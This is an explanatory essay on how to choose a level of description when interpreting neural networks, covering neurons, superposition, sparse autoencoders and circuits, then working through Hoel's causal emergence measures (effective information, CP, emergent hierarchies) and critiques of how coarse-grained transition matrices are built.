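# Choosing the right level of abstraction for interpreting neural networks

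## Neurons, features and circuits as levels of description

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs by examining what happens inside it. A researcher can describe the same network through its individual neurons, through features (patterns of activity across neurons, each standing for one property), or through circuits (groups of parts that together carry out one behaviour). Each of these is a level of description, meaning a choice of variables for explaining how the network works. Researchers disagree about which level is right, and it is not obvious whether the disagreement has an answer or only reflects what different people find convenient.

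### Neurons, activations and layers

A neural network consists of neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. After training, the weights stay fixed and the activations vary with the input.

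If a layer has 512 neurons, its state on one input is a list of 512 numbers, or a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in this activation space is a weighted combination of neurons. The property "contains a dog" might correspond to a single neuron's axis or to a direction that combines thirty neurons.

In some parts of a network, the axes have no special status. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, carry information between layers along a shared channel called the residual stream, to which each component adds its output. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could apply a linear transformation to this kind of representation, undo it in the weights that follow, and get an identical model. The axes do matter inside the transformer's MLP blocks (its ordinary layers of neurons), because the nonlinear function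 there acts on each axis separately. Elhage and colleagues typically reserve the word "neuron" for axes of this second kind, so even neurons, which look like the network's basic hardware, exist only in some parts of it.

### Why one neuron often has several meanings

Interpreting a network would be simplest if each neuron stood for one thing, but only some do. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the image classifier InceptionV1 and found neurons that detect curves at a particular orientation. They supported this with seven kinds of evidence, including a version of the detector whose weights they set by hand. But the same network has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When the researchers looked at what excites this neuron most, they found whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, rather than some subtle shape that all three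 share.

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. This seems to be normal in language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Polysemantic neurons also make the connections between neurons hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

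The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives an example with two features, *f*₁ and *f*₂, each of which equals 1 with a small probability *p* and 0 otherwise. Both are stored in a single number, *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂, so *h* = 1 means that the first feature is present, *h* = −1 that the second is, and *h* = 0 that neither is. Applying a ReLU to *h* recovers the first feature, and applying it to −*h* recovers the second. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and give *h* = 0, the same value as when neither is present. Both are present with probability *p*², so if each feature appears on 1% of inputs, the scheme fails on one input in 10,000. A linear readout never recovers more than half of either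 feature's variance, however rare the features are.

Elhage and colleagues showed that such schemes can arise in training without being built in. They gave a small network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent on 80% of inputs), it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Larger spaces leave far more room because, although *n* dimensions hold only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*.

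The evidence that large language models use superposition is less certain than the idea's popularity suggests. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can occur without it. Shi and colleagues give an example with two features, each on its own neuron. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the features are still perpendicular and there are no more features than neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes superposition as a hypothesis and cites work in which polysemantic neurons arise even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. This uncertainty matters for the choice of level because superposition is the main theoretical reason for giving up on neurons.

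### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, somebody has to find them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector *h* into a longer list *z*, in which most entries are zero. Its decoder *D* then rebuilds *h* by adding up directions from a learned dictionary, each weighted by its entry in *z*. In the standard version, training minimises

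‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

averaged over many activations. The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in *z* and so penalises the use of many features at once, and λ, which the researcher picks, sets the exchange rate between the two. Afterwards a person or a language model looks at the inputs that most activate each dictionary element and gives it a name.

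The dictionaries are large. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* (2023), an early example, decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. The dictionaries in *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) each hold between 10,000 and 100,000 features, with hundreds active at a time.

The early evidence for describing networks in terms of features was that features are easier to understand than neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that SAE features beat neurons on average on automated interpretability scores. Those scores are weaker evidence than they look. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several such evaluations. SAE features also don't form a unique set, which is a serious problem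 for anyone who wants to call them the network's real parts.

### Circuits

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers think carries out one behaviour. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit in InceptionV1 that detects dog heads. One pathway detects heads facing left, and a mirrored pathway detects heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and a later neuron responds to heads facing either way.

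Unlike a neuron or a feature, a circuit is made of nodes, so researchers who study circuits must still choose what the nodes are: whole attention heads (the components that move information between positions in a text), single neurons or SAE features. The literature is inconsistent about this choice. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe circuits as features linked by weights, but their formal definition uses neurons as the nodes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) builds circuits from SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, which gives 425,984 candidate nodes across 26 layers.

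In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits of neurons were as compact and accurate as circuits of SAE features on a test of subject-verb agreement in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Many researchers had assumed that they had to use features because circuits of neurons would be too large. The test used prompts such as "The parents", which calls for "are" and not "is". The team kept a small set of nodes running, replaced every other node of the same type with its average activation, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect result. The team got circuits this small by using a better method for scoring each node's contribution and by taking activations inside the MLP block, where each axis corresponds to one neuron, instead of the block's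 outputs. The second change made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The test covers only a templated grammar task, but it weakens the claim that neurons are too tangled to be worth considering, and it leaves at least two possible levels of description for the same behaviour.

### Four meanings of "feature"

Part of the disagreement hides in the vocabulary. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, list four things that interpretability researchers have meant by "feature":

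1. An individual neuron. This was the early usage, and polysemantic neurons have put it under strain.
2. A linear direction in activation space, along which activity varies with some property of interest. Methods that steer a model by adding a vector to its activations rely on this sense.
3. An element of an SAE's dictionary, the dominant usage now.
4. A component of a circuit, meaning a node in a subnetwork that experiments have causally implicated in a behaviour.

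The ambiguity of "feature" has been attributed to "genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis" rather than carelessness. "The model has a refusal feature" could be any of four claims, and evidence for one may not support another. For example, a direction that makes a model refuse requests may not match any entry in a trained dictionary, let alone a neuron.

In most current work, a feature can be defined as a direction in activation space, or an element of a learned dictionary, that researchers take to represent one property. Definitions differ in how far they require the feature to actually represent that property. Barez and colleagues call something a feature of a concept only if its activation both predicts the concept and causally affects the concept's expression. Joshi and colleagues require only a subspace and treat its meaning as something to establish separately.

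### Interventions and coarse-graining

Testing whether a variable has a causal effect requires changing it. An intervention, written do(*X* = *x*), sets the variable *X* to the value *x* while the rest of the system runs as usual. This differs from observing that *X* has the value *x*. For example, certain activations in a middle layer might reliably predict that a model will refuse a request because an earlier layer causes both the activations and, by a separate route, the refusal. Overwriting the activations would then not affect whether the model refuses.

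Neural networks suit this kind of experiment unusually well because a researcher can stop the computation partway, overwrite any intermediate value, and let the remaining layers run. One such intervention, used by Arora and colleagues, replaces a neuron's activation with its average. Others set it to zero or copy in the value from a run on a different input.

The other tool for comparing levels is coarse-graining, a map that sends many fine-grained states to one coarser state. For example, two neurons that are each either on or off have four joint states: 00, 01, 10 and 11. If a coarse variable *A* is defined as "at least one neuron is on", then 01, 10 and 11 map to "yes" and 00 maps to "no". The pair of neurons is the microscale, the finest description of the system under study, and *A* is a macroscale, a coarser description derived from it. The neurons' states determine the value of *A*,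 but the instruction do(*A* = yes) is incomplete because three different joint states would satisfy it.

Nearly everyone in the debate assumes that the fine-grained facts determine the coarse ones, a relation philosophers call supervenience. This is close to trivial for neural networks, because a feature's value is calculated from the activations, so two runs with identical activations must have identical features. A coarse description therefore never contains information about the network's state that the fine one lacks, and any advantage it has must come from something else.

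The levels that interpretability researchers use fit this scheme imperfectly. An SAE that turns 512 activations into 4,000 feature values increases the number of variables instead of reducing it, and usually reconstructs the original activations with some error. A circuit omits parts of the network that a coarse-graining would merge. Researchers therefore use "higher" and "lower" level more loosely than the two-neuron example suggests.

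### Entropy and mutual information

Several proposals for comparing levels use information theory, and a coin is enough to show the two quantities involved. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable whose values have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, it is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that always lands heads has 0 bits, because there is nothing to learn from tossing it. One that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits.

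Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: *I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*), where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about *Y* and *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the average uncertainty that remains once *X* is known. Suppose a machine detects how a fair coin landed and lights a green lamp for heads or a red one for tails. If the machine is always right, the coin and the lamp share 1 bit of information. If it lights the wrong lamp 10% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the lamp remain after seeing the coin, so they share 0.53 bits. If it picks a lamp at random, they share 0 bits.

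If the perfect machine is given the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the mutual information falls to 0.47 bits, although the machine has not changed. Mutual information depends on both the mechanism and how often each input occurs. An experimenter who places the coin by hand has to choose those frequencies. Effective information, the best-known measure that its supporters have proposed for picking out a level, is calculated with every state set equally often.

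### Three demands on a criterion

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers should treat the level of description as an empirical hypothesis. In practice, they write, people tend to assume that a behaviour is organized at whatever level their method happened to return promising results. Testing the level as a hypothesis would base the choice on more than the analyst's preference, but it requires specifying which results would count against a level and which would support it.

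The first requirement for a criterion is that it distinguish valid descriptions from invalid ones. Descriptions are easy to invent; for example, the sum of the activations of all odd-numbered neurons is a well-defined variable, and supervenience holds for it as for any other. If an account of the network based on that variable is wrong, the criterion must rule it out.

A criterion for choosing a level of description must also rank the valid levels. A complete account of every neuron and weight is accurate by construction, so it will always pass a test of validity alone, and coarser accounts may pass too. Joshi and colleagues call a set of hypotheses that the available experiments cannot distinguish an "equivalence class". If two levels fall into the same class, more data of the same kind will not decide between them, so the criterion must include some other reason to prefer one.

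Finally, it must give the same answer to any two people who ask the same question about the same network, even if they group states differently or choose different sets of interventions. Somebody studying grammar may still need different variables from somebody studying refusal. A formula that looks objective can depend on the analyst's preferences through its inputs. Hu and colleagues note that the results of activation patching (copying activations from one run into another) can already change with the metric and with how the experimenter corrupts the input.

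## Effective information and the claim that one level is best

The theory of causal emergence is the best-known attempt to rank levels of description with a number. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel introduced it in 2013 with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi. They claimed that a coarse description of a system can have stronger causal relationships than the fine-grained description underneath it. If they are right, anyone can find the best level by scoring them all and choosing the one with the highest score.

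The theory accepts supervenience but opposes a conclusion that philosophers often draw from it. In *Brain Organization and Information Integration*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the 2013 paper, Hoel (2016) describes this as the causal exclusion argument. It holds that the fine-grained mechanisms fix everything else, so they already account for all the causation and leave none for a higher level. According to the 2013 paper, however, nobody can know this without measuring causation at each level.

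Hoel (2026), in *Quantifying emergent complexity*, illustrates the idea with a thermostat that reads 20°C. A complete account of the air molecules in the room would predict the reading. But only the room's temperature was necessary for it, not that exact arrangement of molecules, because a vast number of other arrangements would have produced the same reading. Effective information is an attempt to quantify this intuition.

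### How to calculate effective information

Tononi and Olaf Sporns first used effective information (EI) to measure how strongly one part of a system influences another. Hoel and colleagues applied it to whole systems. Suppose a system has *n* possible states. An experimenter sets it into each of them equally often and records which state follows. The results fill a transition matrix *T*, in which *Tᵢⱼ* is the probability that state *i* leads to state *j*. EI is the mutual information between the state that the experimenter set and the state that followed. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, give a form that needs only the matrix, which is equivalent to

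EI = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *Tᵢⱼ* log₂(*Tᵢⱼ* / *qⱼ*)

where *qⱼ* is the average of column *j*, or the overall probability of ending up in state *j* across all the experiments. For each state *i*, the inner sum measures how far its effects differ from the average effects of all states. If setting the system to *i* leaves the odds of every outcome as they were, *i* contributes nothing.

Unlike the mutual information between the coin and the lamp, EI depends only on the transition matrix, because the frequencies of the interventions are fixed. *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) compares the procedure to a randomised trial, in which random assignment prevents whatever normally determines treatment from distorting its measured effects.

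The same paper works through three systems, each with the four states 00, 01, 10 and 11. In the first, every state leads to exactly one next state, and no two states lead to the same one. The intervention therefore determines the effect, and EI reaches its maximum for four states, log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In another, every state leads to each of the four states with probability 1/4, so the choice of intervention makes no difference to the effect and EI is 0 bits.

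In the remaining system, states 00 and 01 each lead to 00, 01 or 10 with probability 1/3, while 10 and 11 always lead to 11. Averaging the rows gives *q* = (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2), which has an entropy of 1.79 bits. The first two rows have an entropy of 1.58 bits each and the last two have none, so an average of 0.79 bits of uncertainty remains once the intervention is known. EI is therefore 1.79 − 0.79 = 1 bit. An intervention on this system determines only whether the next state is 11.

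This system falls short of 2 bits for two reasons: some states have unpredictable effects, and some have the same effects as others. Hoel measures these separately. If *C* is the state that the experimenter sets (the cause) and *E* is the state that follows (the effect), then

determinism = 1 − *H*(*E* | *C*) / log₂ *n*

degeneracy = 1 − *H*(*E*) / log₂ *n*

Determinism is 1 when every state has a single certain effect and 0 when every effect is random. Degeneracy is 0 when the effects, taken together, cover all the states evenly. It is 1 when every state leads to the same place, in which case the system is perfectly predictable but no intervention changes anything. The mixed system has a determinism of 0.60 and a degeneracy of 0.10. Hoel calls the difference between the two, here 0.5, the system's effectiveness, and log₂ *n* its size. EI is the product:

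EI = size × effectiveness = log₂ *n* × (determinism − degeneracy)

For the mixed system this gives 2 × 0.5 = 1 bit again.

Hoel defended the size term by comparing a light switch with a dial. The switch has two positions and controls a bulb with two states, while the dial has 256 positions and controls a bulb with 256 levels of brightness. Both have an effectiveness of 1, because each position has one effect that no other position produces. But the dial offers far more control, which is reflected in its EI of 8 bits, compared with 1 bit for the switch.

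### Why a coarser description can score higher

Coarse-graining always reduces size because it leaves fewer states. It therefore increases effective information only if it raises effectiveness by a larger factor than it reduces size.

A network of three binary neurons shows how this can happen. Each neuron fires at the next step only if all three fire now. Of the eight possible states, seven lead to 000, and 111 leads to itself. Determinism is 1, but degeneracy is high (0.82). Setting the network to 111 raises the probability that 111 comes next from 1/8 to 1, which gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Setting it to any other state only raises the probability of 000 from 7/8 to 1, which gives 0.19 bits. The average over all eight states is 0.54 bits, out of a possible 3.

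A coarser description of the same network has one variable with two states, "all on" and "not all on". Seven fine-grained states count as "not all on". The theory defines a coarse intervention as an average over the fine-grained ones that would realise it, so an experimenter setting the variable to "not all on" picks one of the seven at random. The choice makes no difference here because all seven lead to 000. Each coarse state therefore leads to itself, and EI is 1 bit. Causal emergence is the coarse EI minus the fine-grained EI, in this case 0.46 bits.

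The 2013 paper splits this difference into two parts. Effectiveness rises from 0.18 to 1, which adds 0.82 bits at the new size of 1 bit. Size falls from 3 bits to 1, which subtracts 0.36 bits at the old effectiveness of 0.18. The gap widens in larger networks of the same kind. With ten neurons that fire only when all ten are firing, effective information is about 0.01 bits at the microscale and still 1 bit for "all on or not".

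Noise can have the same effect as degeneracy. In one of Hoel's examples, seven of eight states lead at random to any of those seven, and the eighth leads to itself. This system has no degeneracy, but its EI is also 0.54 bits (0.55 in Hoel's rounding), and merging the seven states again gives 1 bit. EI alone cannot distinguish a noisy network from a predictable one whose next state depends little on its current state.

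The deterministic case is the relevant one for artificial neural networks, because the same activations in one layer of a trained network normally produce the same activations in the next. Degeneracy is still common. For instance, many different inputs to a ReLU neuron produce an output of zero.

Hoel's deterministic example is a network of six AND gates, each of which switches on only if both of its inputs are on. The network has 64 states, giving it a size of 6 bits, but its degeneracy is 0.59 and its EI is 2.43 bits. A search over all possible coarse-grainings found one with eight states, an effectiveness of 1 and an EI of 3 bits. One wiring that reproduces these numbers arranges the gates in three pairs, where each gate takes input from both gates in the previous pair. When an experimenter sets all 64 states equally often, each pair switches on with probability 1/4, which gives 0.81 bits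 per pair, or 2.43 bits in total. If each pair is instead treated as one element that is on when both of its gates are on, every element copies the previous one, and the three elements give 3 bits.

In a noisy version with four AND gates, coarse-graining raised EI from 1.15 to 1.55 bits and effectiveness from 0.29 to 0.78. About nine tenths of the gain in effectiveness came from averaging out noise.

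Causal emergence requires some states to be more useful to intervene on than others, so it does not occur in every system. If every state leads to its own unique successor, effectiveness is already 1, and merging states can only reduce EI. Hoel also shows that the microscale always has the highest EI in a system with symmetric causal relationships, meaning that each row of the matrix contains the same probabilities in a different order and all the columns have equal sums.

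### Error correction and causal capacity

It may still seem odd that a description with less information about the network's state can score higher on an information measure. Hoel explains this by analogy with sending messages over a noisy channel. A channel takes an input *X* and produces an output *Y* with fixed probabilities, so it has the same form as a transition matrix. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that the amount of information that gets through depends on how often the sender uses each input. The channel's capacity is the most that any choice of frequencies can achieve:

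capacity = max over *p*(*X*) of *I*(*X*; *Y*)

Suppose a channel with four inputs scrambles the first three among themselves and always delivers the fourth correctly. A sender who uses all four equally often, as separate symbols, tries to send 2 bits per use, but only 0.81 bits get through. If the sender instead treats the first three as one symbol, they try to send only 1 bit per use, and all of it arrives. In Hoel's example, a 12-bit message then takes twelve uses of the channel instead of six, but it arrives without errors.

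On this analogy, interventions are the messages, effects are what the receiver gets, and a macroscale is an error-correcting code. Hoel defines a system's causal capacity as the highest EI any permitted model of it can reach. Each model has its own set of interventions. Setting the two coarse states of the three-neuron network equally often means setting 111 half the time and each of the other seven states 1/14 of the time, whereas the microscale calculation sets every state 1/8 of the time. Hoel calls this difference a warping of the intervention distribution, and critics of the theory have objected to it. In this version of the theory, the best level is the one whose interventions make full use of the causal capacity.

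Hoel counts any model with fewer states as a macroscale, so a macroscale doesn't have to be a coarse-graining. It can also leave out states or parts of the system, or hold a part fixed in the background. In one example with eight states, six lead to any of the eight with equal probability, and each of the other two always leads back to itself. The full system has an EI of 0.63 bits. A model that includes only the last two states has an EI of 1 bit, so it counts as causally emergent.

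This broader definition would bring circuits, which omit parts of a network, under the same theory as coarse-grainings. But it also lets a model score higher by leaving out the states in which the system behaves randomly, as happened in the eight-state example. A model that covers two of the eight states might be useful for some purpose, but it isn't obviously a better account of the system. Hoel does not try to specify which omissions are legitimate, but points out that causal capacity gets closer to the full capacity of the channel as one allows more kinds of modelling choice.

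Neuroscientists disagree about whether brain circuits work at the level of single neurons or of groups. Hoel concluded from the theory that they could measure EI in larger and larger groups until it peaks, and then concentrate their experiments on that scale. Applied to a language model, the same proposal would make the level with the highest EI the right one, even if its users find another level easier to read.

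### Causal Emergence 2.0

Hoel has since revised the theory in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025), a preprint of a paper that appeared in 2026. The preprint lists two faults in the original version. The original relied on EI, which requires weighting states equally and, according to Hoel, misses some cases of causal emergence. It also selected a single level, although many systems seem to work at several. A computer, for example, has circuitry, machine code and an operating system. Hoel suggests applying the revised theory to AI interpretability, in particular to analyse the structure of deep neural networks at several scales.

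The new version starts from two properties of a cause. Its sufficiency is the probability that the effect follows from it, *P*(*e* | *c*). Its necessity is 1 minus the probability that the effect would have followed from some other cause, 1 − *P*(*e* | not *c*). In the three-neuron network, every state is fully sufficient for its successor. State 111 is also fully necessary for 111, since no other state leads there. State 010 has a necessity of only 1/7 for 000, because six of the seven alternatives also lead to 000. The average necessity across the eight states is 1/4. In the two-state description, sufficiency and necessity are both 1.

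*Consilience in Causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2025) makes the case for building on these two properties. It examines a dozen measures of causation from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields, nearly all of which combine sufficiency and necessity in some way. The philosopher Ellery Eells, for example, measured a cause's strength by how much it raises the probability of its effect, *P*(*e* | *c*) − *P*(*e* | not *c*), which equals sufficiency plus necessity minus 1. Comolatti and Hoel then compared the measures on a 16-state model that alternates between two groups of eight states. Every measure scored the two-group description higher than the 16-state description in some cases, and EI was the most conservative measure.

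This result makes it unlikely that causal emergence is a quirk of one formula, but it is weaker evidence that causal emergence is common. The measures share components, so their agreement counts for less than agreement among a dozen independent tests. Comolatti and Hoel also built the model so that its two-group description would be perfectly deterministic and non-degenerate, however noisy the individual states were.

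To score a whole level, the new theory generally uses determinism and degeneracy, which extend sufficiency and necessity to all of a system's states at once. With "specificity" as the name for 1 − degeneracy, the CP score (short for "causal primitives") is

CP = determinism + specificity − 1

which is the same as determinism minus degeneracy. Substituting the definitions of the two terms gives

CP = [1 − *H*(*E* | *C*) / log₂ *n*] + *H*(*E*) / log₂ *n* − 1

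= [*H*(*E*) − *H*(*E* | *C*)] / log₂ *n*

= *I*(*C*; *E*) / log₂ *n*

CP is therefore the mutual information between causes and effects, divided by the logarithm of the number of states. With all states set equally often, the mutual information is EI, and CP is the effectiveness from the 2013 theory under a new name. Hoel acknowledges that the two are equivalent. The quantity was already in use for this purpose: *Flickering Emergences*, from 2022, defined emergence by the ratio of effectiveness at the two levels. (Hoel also calculates a version of CP directly from average sufficiency and necessity. It gives slightly different numbers, such as 0.25 instead of 0.18 for the three neurons.)

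The identity also weakens one of Hoel's arguments against rival theories of emergence. Hoel faults two of them for using mutual information because it depends on the distribution of the data. But CP is also a mutual information. The difference is that CP's distribution is over interventions, which the analyst chooses, and need not match the data.

### What changes when the size term goes

The new score, CP, is EI without the size term, and removing that term can change which level scores highest. Hoel's example is a system of eight states in two blocks of four. Each state leads to any of the four states in its own block with probability 1/4. Over all interventions, the eight outcomes are equally likely, so their entropy is 3 bits. Once the intervention is known, four equally likely outcomes remain, with an entropy of 2 bits. EI is the difference, 1 bit. In the coarse description, each block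 is one state that leads to itself, so EI is again 1 bit. EI therefore shows no causal emergence, even though the blocks look like the system's natural units, whereas CP rises from 1/3 in the eight-state description to 1 in the coarse one.

This rise comes entirely from the identity's divisor, which falls from log₂ 8 = 3 to log₂ 2 = 1. The mutual information is 1 bit at both levels. The interventions also match, because setting each of the eight states 1/8 of the time sets each block half of the time. Hoel would say that causation has become stronger, since a state produces any particular successor only a quarter of the time, while a block produces its successor every time. But merging interchangeable states without losing any information about what happens next is also the textbook case of successful compression. Hoel set out to show that macroscales add something beyond compression, and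 it's hard to see what they add in this example.

Hoel also varied this system by gradually shifting probability within each block until every state led only to itself. The block description's advantage in CP shrank steadily and disappeared once the microscale was perfect too. This is reasonable, because grouping the states should become less attractive as the differences between them start to matter. EI showed no causal emergence at any point.

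Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, give an example of a six-state system with a CP of 0.63 at the microscale. Grouping the states into well-chosen pairs raises CP to 0.84, because each pair mostly leads back to itself. Another grouping with the same number of coarse states lowers CP to 0.13, so CP can distinguish a good grouping from a bad one of the same size. Multiplying CP by log₂ of the number of states gives EI, which is 0.63 × log₂ 6 = 1.63 bits for the six states and 0.84 × log₂ 3 = 1.33 bits for the three pairs. The six-state description is therefore better than the pairs under the original theory, which uses EI, but worse under the new one, which uses CP.

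| System | Number of states, fine → coarse | EI in bits | CP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three neurons | 8 → 2 | 0.54 → 1 | 0.18 → 1 |
| Six AND gates | 64 → 8 | 2.43 → 3 | 0.41 → 1 |
| Two blocks of four | 8 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 0.33 → 1 |
| Six states in pairs | 6 → 3 | 1.63 → 1.33 | 0.63 → 0.84 |

Hoel drops the size term because it changes with the number of states, which makes it hard to follow how causation varies from one level to the next. Without that term, CP does not distinguish the light switch from the dial, and the difference between them was the original argument for including size. Both score 1, as does any description in which every state has a unique successor.

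Ties at the maximum are therefore easy to produce. In another of Hoel's examples, four states each have a unique successor and four more are interchangeable, which gives a CP of 0.66. Merging the interchangeable four leaves five states and raises CP to 1, where it stays as more states are merged along Hoel's chosen route. Hoel breaks the tie by choosing the description with the most states, which here has five. That description also has the highest EI, at log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, up from 2 bits for the original eight states.

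Hoel also allows analysts who want a single level to put the size term back and weigh it against CP. This is sensible practical advice, but it makes the choice depend on the analyst's preference again. Two people could study the same system, consider the same groupings and set states equally often, and still disagree about the six-state example because one values detail more. The theory of causation that Hoel relies on doesn't determine how much an extra state is worth.

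### A hierarchy in place of one winner

The larger change in Causal Emergence 2.0 is that it counts what each level adds instead of selecting a single level. In the original theory, a macroscale with a higher EI displaced the microscale, a result Hoel now calls counterintuitive. For interpretability, the new theory would mean that a neuron-level account and a coarser account of the same network could both be right, with each capturing part of the network's causal structure.

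Hoel measures each level's contribution along a path that starts at the microscale and merges states step by step. A level's contribution is its increase in CP over the previous level. The path may include only dynamically consistent levels, whose own dynamics match the coarse-grained dynamics of the microscale. A system's emergent complexity is the entropy of the contributions along the path, so it is high when many levels contribute and zero when only one does. In one pair of eight-state examples, emergent complexity was 1.67 bits for the system whose gains were concentrated near the top and 2.56 bits for a similar system with more intermediate structure.

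A single path ignores most of the possible descriptions. Jansma and Hoel therefore consider all of them. Every way of dividing a system's states into groups, or partition, counts as a level. There are 15 partitions of four states, 52 of five and 4,140 of eight. They form a lattice, with the microscale at the bottom, a single all-inclusive group at the top, and each partition above those that it can be made from by merging groups. For each partition, the method has three steps:

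1. Build the coarse transition matrix and calculate its CP.
2. Find the highest CP among all the finer partitions below it.
3. Subtract the second number from the first. If the result is positive, the partition contributes that amount.

Jansma and Hoel call the set of contributing partitions the emergent hierarchy. They drop the requirement of dynamical consistency and report that it made no significant difference to their results, but they do not show the data.

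On small systems, the method can give an intuitive answer. One example has five states: a source, two states that form a cycle, and two sinks. Only five of the 52 partitions contribute, and the one that groups the states into source, cycle and sinks contributes the most. Other systems are "bottom-heavy", with most of the gains close to the microscale, or "top-heavy", with most of them near the top. Jansma and Hoel also show how to design a system in which just one macroscale contributes. They use loops of states where the system moves to the next state with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays put. Merging a whole loop into one state raises CP, but merging only part of it does not.

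They also grew networks of 40 states, using a setting that controlled how strongly new states tended to connect to those that already had many connections. The hierarchies were bottom-heavy when this tendency was weak and top-heavy when it was strong. The contributions were most varied and widely spread near the setting that produces scale-free networks. Forty states are too many for an exhaustive search, so they used an algorithm that follows only the most promising mergers.

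Jansma and Hoel expect the contributing levels to be a small subset of the possible ones. The three-neuron network is a counterexample. Suppose a partition keeps 111 alone in one group and divides the other seven states in any way. If there are *m* groups, setting the network to each group equally often leads to 111 with probability 1/*m* and otherwise to the group that contains 000. CP is the entropy of that outcome divided by log₂ *m*. As *m* falls from 8 to 2, CP rises with every merger, from 0.18 through 0.21, 0.25, 0.31, 0.41 and 0.58 to 1. Each of these partitions therefore has a higher CP than all the finer ones below it, so each contributes.

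There are 877 ways to divide seven states into groups, so 877 of the network's 4,140 levels, or about a fifth, belong to its emergent hierarchy. One of them merges 010 with 101 and leaves every other state separate, which nobody would propose as a natural level. That early merger contributes 0.03, while the last step, to "all on or not", contributes 0.42, the largest gain of any level. The sizes of the contributions can therefore still be used to identify the description a person would choose, but membership in the hierarchy is poor evidence that a level is a real part of how the network works.

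## How the choice of coarse-graining changes the result

The theory of causal emergence scores a macroscale from its transition matrix. An analyst has to build this matrix from the fine-grained one by averaging over states that may behave differently. Critics argue that this averaging can produce a macroscale that misdescribes the system but still scores well.

### Building the coarse transition matrix

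Suppose a system has three states: *a* always leads to *b*, *b* always leads to *c*, and *c* leads back to itself. An analyst merges *a* and *b* into one coarse state, *A*, and leaves *c* alone. Building the coarse matrix takes two steps:

1. Add up the columns of the merged states. State *a* leads to *b*, which is now part of *A*, so *a* leads to *A* with probability 1. States *b* and *c* lead to *c* with probability 1.
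2. Average the rows of the merged states. Row *a* gives *c* a probability of 0 and row *b* gives it a probability of 1, so *A* leads to *c* with probability 1/2 and stays in *A* with probability 1/2.

In general, the probability that coarse state *A* leads to coarse state *B* is

*T*(*A* → *B*) = (1/|*A*|) Σ_{*i* in *A*} Σ_{*j* in *B*} *Tᵢⱼ*

where |*A*| is the number of fine-grained states in *A*.

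Adding columns requires no assumption, because the probability of landing in a group is the sum of the probabilities of landing in each of its members. Averaging rows requires assuming that someone who sets the system to *A* is equally likely to put it in each member of *A*. Running the coarse model for more than one step also requires assuming that the next coarse state depends only on the current coarse state, not on which of its members the system occupies.

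*A Law of Emergence* (2025) offers a reasonable defence of equal weights. To avoid adding arbitrary structure of the experimenter's own, it recommends the highest-entropy distribution over fine-grained states that produces the desired coarse state, which gives the states within a group equal weights. However, these weights depend on how the analyst lists the states. Suppose the analyst splits *b* into two states that differ in some irrelevant detail and both lead to *c*. *A* now has three members, two of which lead to *c*, so its probability of leading to *c* rises from 1/2 to 2/3 even though the system has not changed.

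Klein and Hoel (2019), in *The emergence of informative higher scales in complex networks*, propose instead weighting each member of a group by how much input it receives from outside the group, or by how often the system occupies it in the long run. Neither works for the three-state chain. No state outside *A* leads into it, and in the long run the system is always in *c*, so both weightings give *a* and *b* a weight of zero.

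### Ambiguous interventions

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that Hoel's theory allows ambiguous interventions, whose effects depend on how somebody carries them out. In the chain, setting the system to *A* can mean putting it in *a*, from which it has no chance of reaching *c* at the next step, or in *b*, from which it is certain to reach *c*. The coarse model's probability of 1/2 is wrong in both cases.

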